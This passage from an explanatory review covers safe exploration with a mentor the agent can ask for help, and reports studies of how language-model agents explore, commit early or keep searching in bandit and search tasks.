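Ignoring constants, this means that with one dimension and 100 million rounds, the agent asks in about 1% of rounds. With ten dimensions, it asks in 43% of rounds over the same period and 28% over a trillion rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

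Their agent is guaranteed only to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's can approach the best possible reward. However, Kosoy's result requires finitely many hypotheses and states.

### Objections to relying on a mentor

Mentors make mistakes. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each round, then over a million rounds it has a 63% chance of causing at least one, and an agent that matches it could be just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

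Kosoy's agent is especially sensitive to the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor accidentally uses a harmful shortcut once, the agent concludes that the shortcut is harmless and keeps using it until the machine is wrecked. The pessimistic agent would wait until the mentor had used the shortcut 293 times without damage, but a mentor who tried to use a harmful shortcut that many times would have a 95% chance of wrecking the machine. Pessimism therefore prevents the agent, but not the mentor, from causing the first disaster.

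A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. But Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Handing control to the mentor doesn't rely on the mentor recognising such sequences, but the agent must ask in time.

Asking also takes up the mentor's time. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a price for each request, and the agent asks only if the estimated value of the advice, minus a margin for error, is at least that price. With an estimate of 5, a margin of 2 and a price of 4, the agent doesn't ask. The advice could be worth as much as 7, so the agent may miss a gain of up to 3. In general, each missed gain is less than twice the margin. This rule saves money, but it is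 risky where mistakes are irreversible, because the agent asks less when it is less sure what the advice is worth. In that setting, a cautious designer would add the margin instead of subtracting it.

A mentor may also answer too slowly. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives, much as an agent without a mentor can abstain. He argues that providing help on request is still more practical than constant supervision, and that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision.

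Recognising when to ask is a harder problem. The similarity test assumes that the agent can measure exactly how much one situation resembles another, and Plaut describes an experiment in which standard methods failed to do this. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, one of them an ensemble, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level.

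Two simple rules did best. Under the first, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut explains that the second rule worked because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, so the agent could still benefit from asking after it had been acting for a long time. If reaching the wrong place were deadly, many of those requests would come too late.

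Finally, a mentor may never take the action the agent needs to learn about. If the mentor always declines the shortcut, the pessimistic agent in the example learns this from its first request, never asks again, and forgoes 0.5 a round if the shortcut is harmless. Kosoy rules this out by assuming that, in every state, the mentor sometimes acts optimally, but a designer may have no way to check that assumption.

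A careful mentor also avoids dangerous states, so an agent can learn little from its ordinary behaviour about how to escape from one. If a gust of wind pushes a drone into a spin that its pilot has always avoided, Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask for help because its records contain nothing similar. The pilot would then have to recover from a spin for the first time.

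## How language model agents stop exploring

A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can act as an agent if a program describes the situation to it and carries out the action it writes back. Such an agent usually has no interval, posterior or threshold that determines when it stops exploring. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave without one. Each model passed simple arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. In each of 50 rounds, the model saw how often it had asked each helper and how often each had been right. The researchers also wrote in the prompt that a helper with very few attempts might be underexplored.

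The test was run 30 times with each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. In most runs, the model settled on one helper within a few rounds and gave it nearly all the remaining questions. Sometimes this was the worse helper. UCB1, the bandit algorithm with an exploration bonus, usually favoured the better helper but kept trying both.

### Early lock-in and wrong choices

An agent that explores well can still settle on the worse helper, because 50 rounds are far fewer than the roughly 530 needed to identify the better one with a 5% chance of error. Even an agent that asked each helper 25 times and then picked the one with more correct answers would be wrong about 24% of the time.

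The choice of helper also mattered little. Over 50 rounds, an agent that always asked the worse helper would lose an expected five correct answers. One that picked a helper at random and kept it would lose an expected 2.5, so no strategy could beat it by more than that on average. As with incomplete learning, an agent can be right to stop exploring before it knows which option is better if the run is short. But the prompt did not include the number of rounds, so the models could not work out whether stopping early was worthwhile.

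The evidence of a fault is that the models settled on one helper early, when their records gave little reason to prefer either. They also settled early when Choi and colleagues varied the first helper's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the second's at 0.5. With rates of 0.1 and 0.5, ten trials of each helper would identify the better one about 98% of the time, yet Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly every question to the worse one. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled after little testing.

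In another experiment, four models answered difficult science questions and chose which of the others to consult. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen2.5-7B was probably the best of the three available, because its own first answers were right 35% of the time, compared with 28% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% for Mistral-7B. GPT-5 may therefore have chosen well, although Choi and colleagues describe its behaviour as commitment to an arbitrary early favourite. But GPT-5 consulted the other two models only three times in total, which was too few to establish that Qwen2.5-7B was the best choice.

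### What an exploration bonus changed

Asking a model to explore can improve its performance. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5. When prompted to maximise reward by pulling the best arm, the models often committed early to a worse one. They did better when prompted to maximise reward by finding out which arm was best. Even then, GPT-4 struggled when the arms' success rates differed by only 0.2.

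Choi and colleagues' prompt already included a reminder to explore, so they tried giving Qwen2.5-7B an explicit formula. UCB1 gives each helper a score of

average + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has asked that helper. Suppose that after ten rounds one helper has been right five times out of eight and the other once out of two. Their averages are 0.625 and 0.5, but their scores are 1.16 and 1.57, so the agent should ask the second helper next.

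The helpers' success rates were set to 0.6 and 0.4. With the original prompt, 50% of runs ended with the model choosing the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds, which is no better than choosing a helper at random at the start and never switching. Adding the formula to the prompt reduced this share to 23.3%. When a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to choose, the share fell to 0%, the same as for UCB1 without a model. Qwen2.5-7B could therefore use the scores but not reliably calculate them.

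An uncertainty bonus also helped in a harder task, in which ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held different passages of text and consulted one another over five rounds to answer questions. When the models chose whom to consult, 22.6% of their final answers exactly matched the correct one. When an algorithm chose, using a prediction of each helper's usefulness plus the bonus, 31.3% did. Without the bonus, the same algorithm scored 21.0%, so the predictions alone did not improve on the models' own choices. Describing the helpers' records in words instead of numbers did not help the models choose better.

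The benefit was smaller for a group of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. The algorithm's regret was about the same as when the models chose for themselves, probably because the choice of helper matters less when all the helpers are capable. The algorithm still led to higher final accuracy on a second set of questions, at 76.5% compared with 72.2%.

### Misleading labels

A standard bandit algorithm ignores the names of its actions, but a language model has learned associations with those words. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much the names matter. The agents chose among three actions with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one condition the actions were labeled "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. In another the labels were random strings of characters.

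The table gives regret in a scenario where the agent recommends clothing. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best action, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Model | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

UCB1 scored 0.15. The rewards in these runs had no noise, so trying each action once would have revealed the best one. With swapped labels, OLMo-3.1-32B kept choosing the action called "Highest" and received a reward of 25 when 75 was available. Correct labels also reduced exploration, but this did no harm because the models' first guess was right.

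Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected by these labels. It did worse when the labels were descriptions of clothing that it could judge from general knowledge. Its regret was 0.07 when that knowledge favored the best action and 0.56 when it favored the worst. Each condition had only ten runs, so the figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the large differences for Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

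The models also generally explored more when rewards were negative. Austin and colleagues tested this by subtracting 100 from every mean reward, which gave −25, −50 and −75 and left the differences between actions unchanged. In a further test, they forced the first choice and set its reward to a value between −2 and 2. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B were much more likely to try another action when that reward was below zero. A model with this bias may stop at a poor action simply because its reward is positive.

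Warning the models that labels might mislead them increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it much more. These changes usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and raised it when the labels were helpful. A designer therefore has to judge whether the model's associations are likely to be right.

### Training models on bandits

Training can improve a model's average reward while making it more likely to abandon the best action. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on bandit problems. Some models learned by imitating worked examples of UCB's calculations. Others learned by reinforcement, with rewards that either depended on the arms they chose or equaled 1 whenever their choice matched UCB's.

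The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter models on 64 five-armed problems of 300 rounds each. The untrained model averaged a reward of 0.79 per round, and the model rewarded for matching UCB averaged 1.05, slightly above UCB's own 1.04. But in six of its 64 runs (9.4%), that model never chose the best arm after the halfway point. The same happened in four runs (6.2%) for the model that imitated worked examples, three (4.7%) for UCB, and none for the untrained model. With counts this small, the difference between the trained models and UCB could easily be chance. The difference between six runs and none is stronger evidence that training made the model greedier.

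The model's written reasoning suggests how this happened. UCB, with the constant the researchers used, gives each arm a score of

average + 0.5 √(ln t / n)

but the model rewarded for matching UCB usually wrote a version with ln(n + 1) in place of ln t. Suppose an arm has averaged 0.3 over two trials. Its UCB score is 1.00 in round 50 and 1.14 in round 300, and it keeps rising until the agent tries the arm again. With the same constant, the model's version gives 0.67 in every round. If another arm averages 1, the model never returns to the first one, even if its two trials were just unlucky.

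Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward for matching UCB encouraged this. Late in a run, UCB nearly always chooses the arm with the highest average, so a model can collect most of the reward by doing the same. The model also made arithmetic errors and sometimes departed from its own formula, and when it did, it chose the arm with the highest average more than 86% of the time.

### Too much testing and too little

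Tests of newer models found errors in both directions. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory search with 160,000 candidates and 60 measurements, each with random noise of about 7%. The models could measure a new candidate or repeat a measurement, and at the end they had to name the best candidate they could find. They had no tools, and their only memory of earlier rounds was the record of orders and results in each prompt.

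On an artificial set of candidates, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 94%, DeepSeek V3.1 91%, Opus 4.7 75% and GPT-6.1 Sol 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and usually chose a candidate it had measured only once. All five models chose a worse candidate than either script did, although the researchers had tuned one of the scripts after seeing its results.

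The models that repeated too many measurements also stopped exploring early, returning to the same few candidates. On data from a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. Giving these models a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition, which suggests that they were failing to generate new candidates themselves. Giving them a summary of their measurements made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, found good candidates but often picked the wrong one. Re-testing the leading candidates in its last round would have recovered only about a quarter of the resulting loss.

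Reasoning at length seems to help models interpret evidence more than it helps them gather it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on a game with four buttons. One button turned red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players had 2 to 15 presses to find the 90% button, and some buttons were unavailable in some rounds. An optimal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 human players averaged about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini.

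Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the unusual one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. With it, the button GPT-5 pressed late in a long game had a 61% probability of being the right one, and its final choice had an 80% probability.

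### Settled behaviour and stated judgments

A model's internal state can show that its behaviour has settled, but not whether it settled too soon. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call commitment premature only if it prevents useful revision. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence, and compared its activations across runs. On questions where the activations were more similar at the fourth step, the runs tended to vary less in length. But similarity was about as high on questions the model consistently got wrong (0.93) as on those it usually got right (0.90). Much of the link arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence. They found a similar link between activations and behaviour in Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium.

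A designer might instead ask the model to assess its evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that could take up to eight actions to search for information and answer a question. In some runs, the researchers replaced every search result with an irrelevant paragraph. They asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful.

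The models rated these results useless 97–100% of the time but rarely acted on that rating. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents kept searching on at least 93% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

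The models' estimates of their own success did not determine when they stopped either. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering immediately, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. When told how many actions they had, the smaller models waited until the last one to answer. Doubling the limit from eight to sixteen led them to make about twice as many searches on a failing source without answering more questions correctly.

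Writing a stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, so Zhang and colleagues put it in the program that runs the agent. After the model judged five results in a row useless, the program allowed it only to answer. This raised every model's success when the source failed, and doubling the limit no longer delayed the answer. The rule still relies on the model's judgments, which can also miss useful results. When Qwen2.5-7B first retrieved a relevant paragraph, it recognised it as useful only 57% of the time, so the rule could sometimes end a search that was working.
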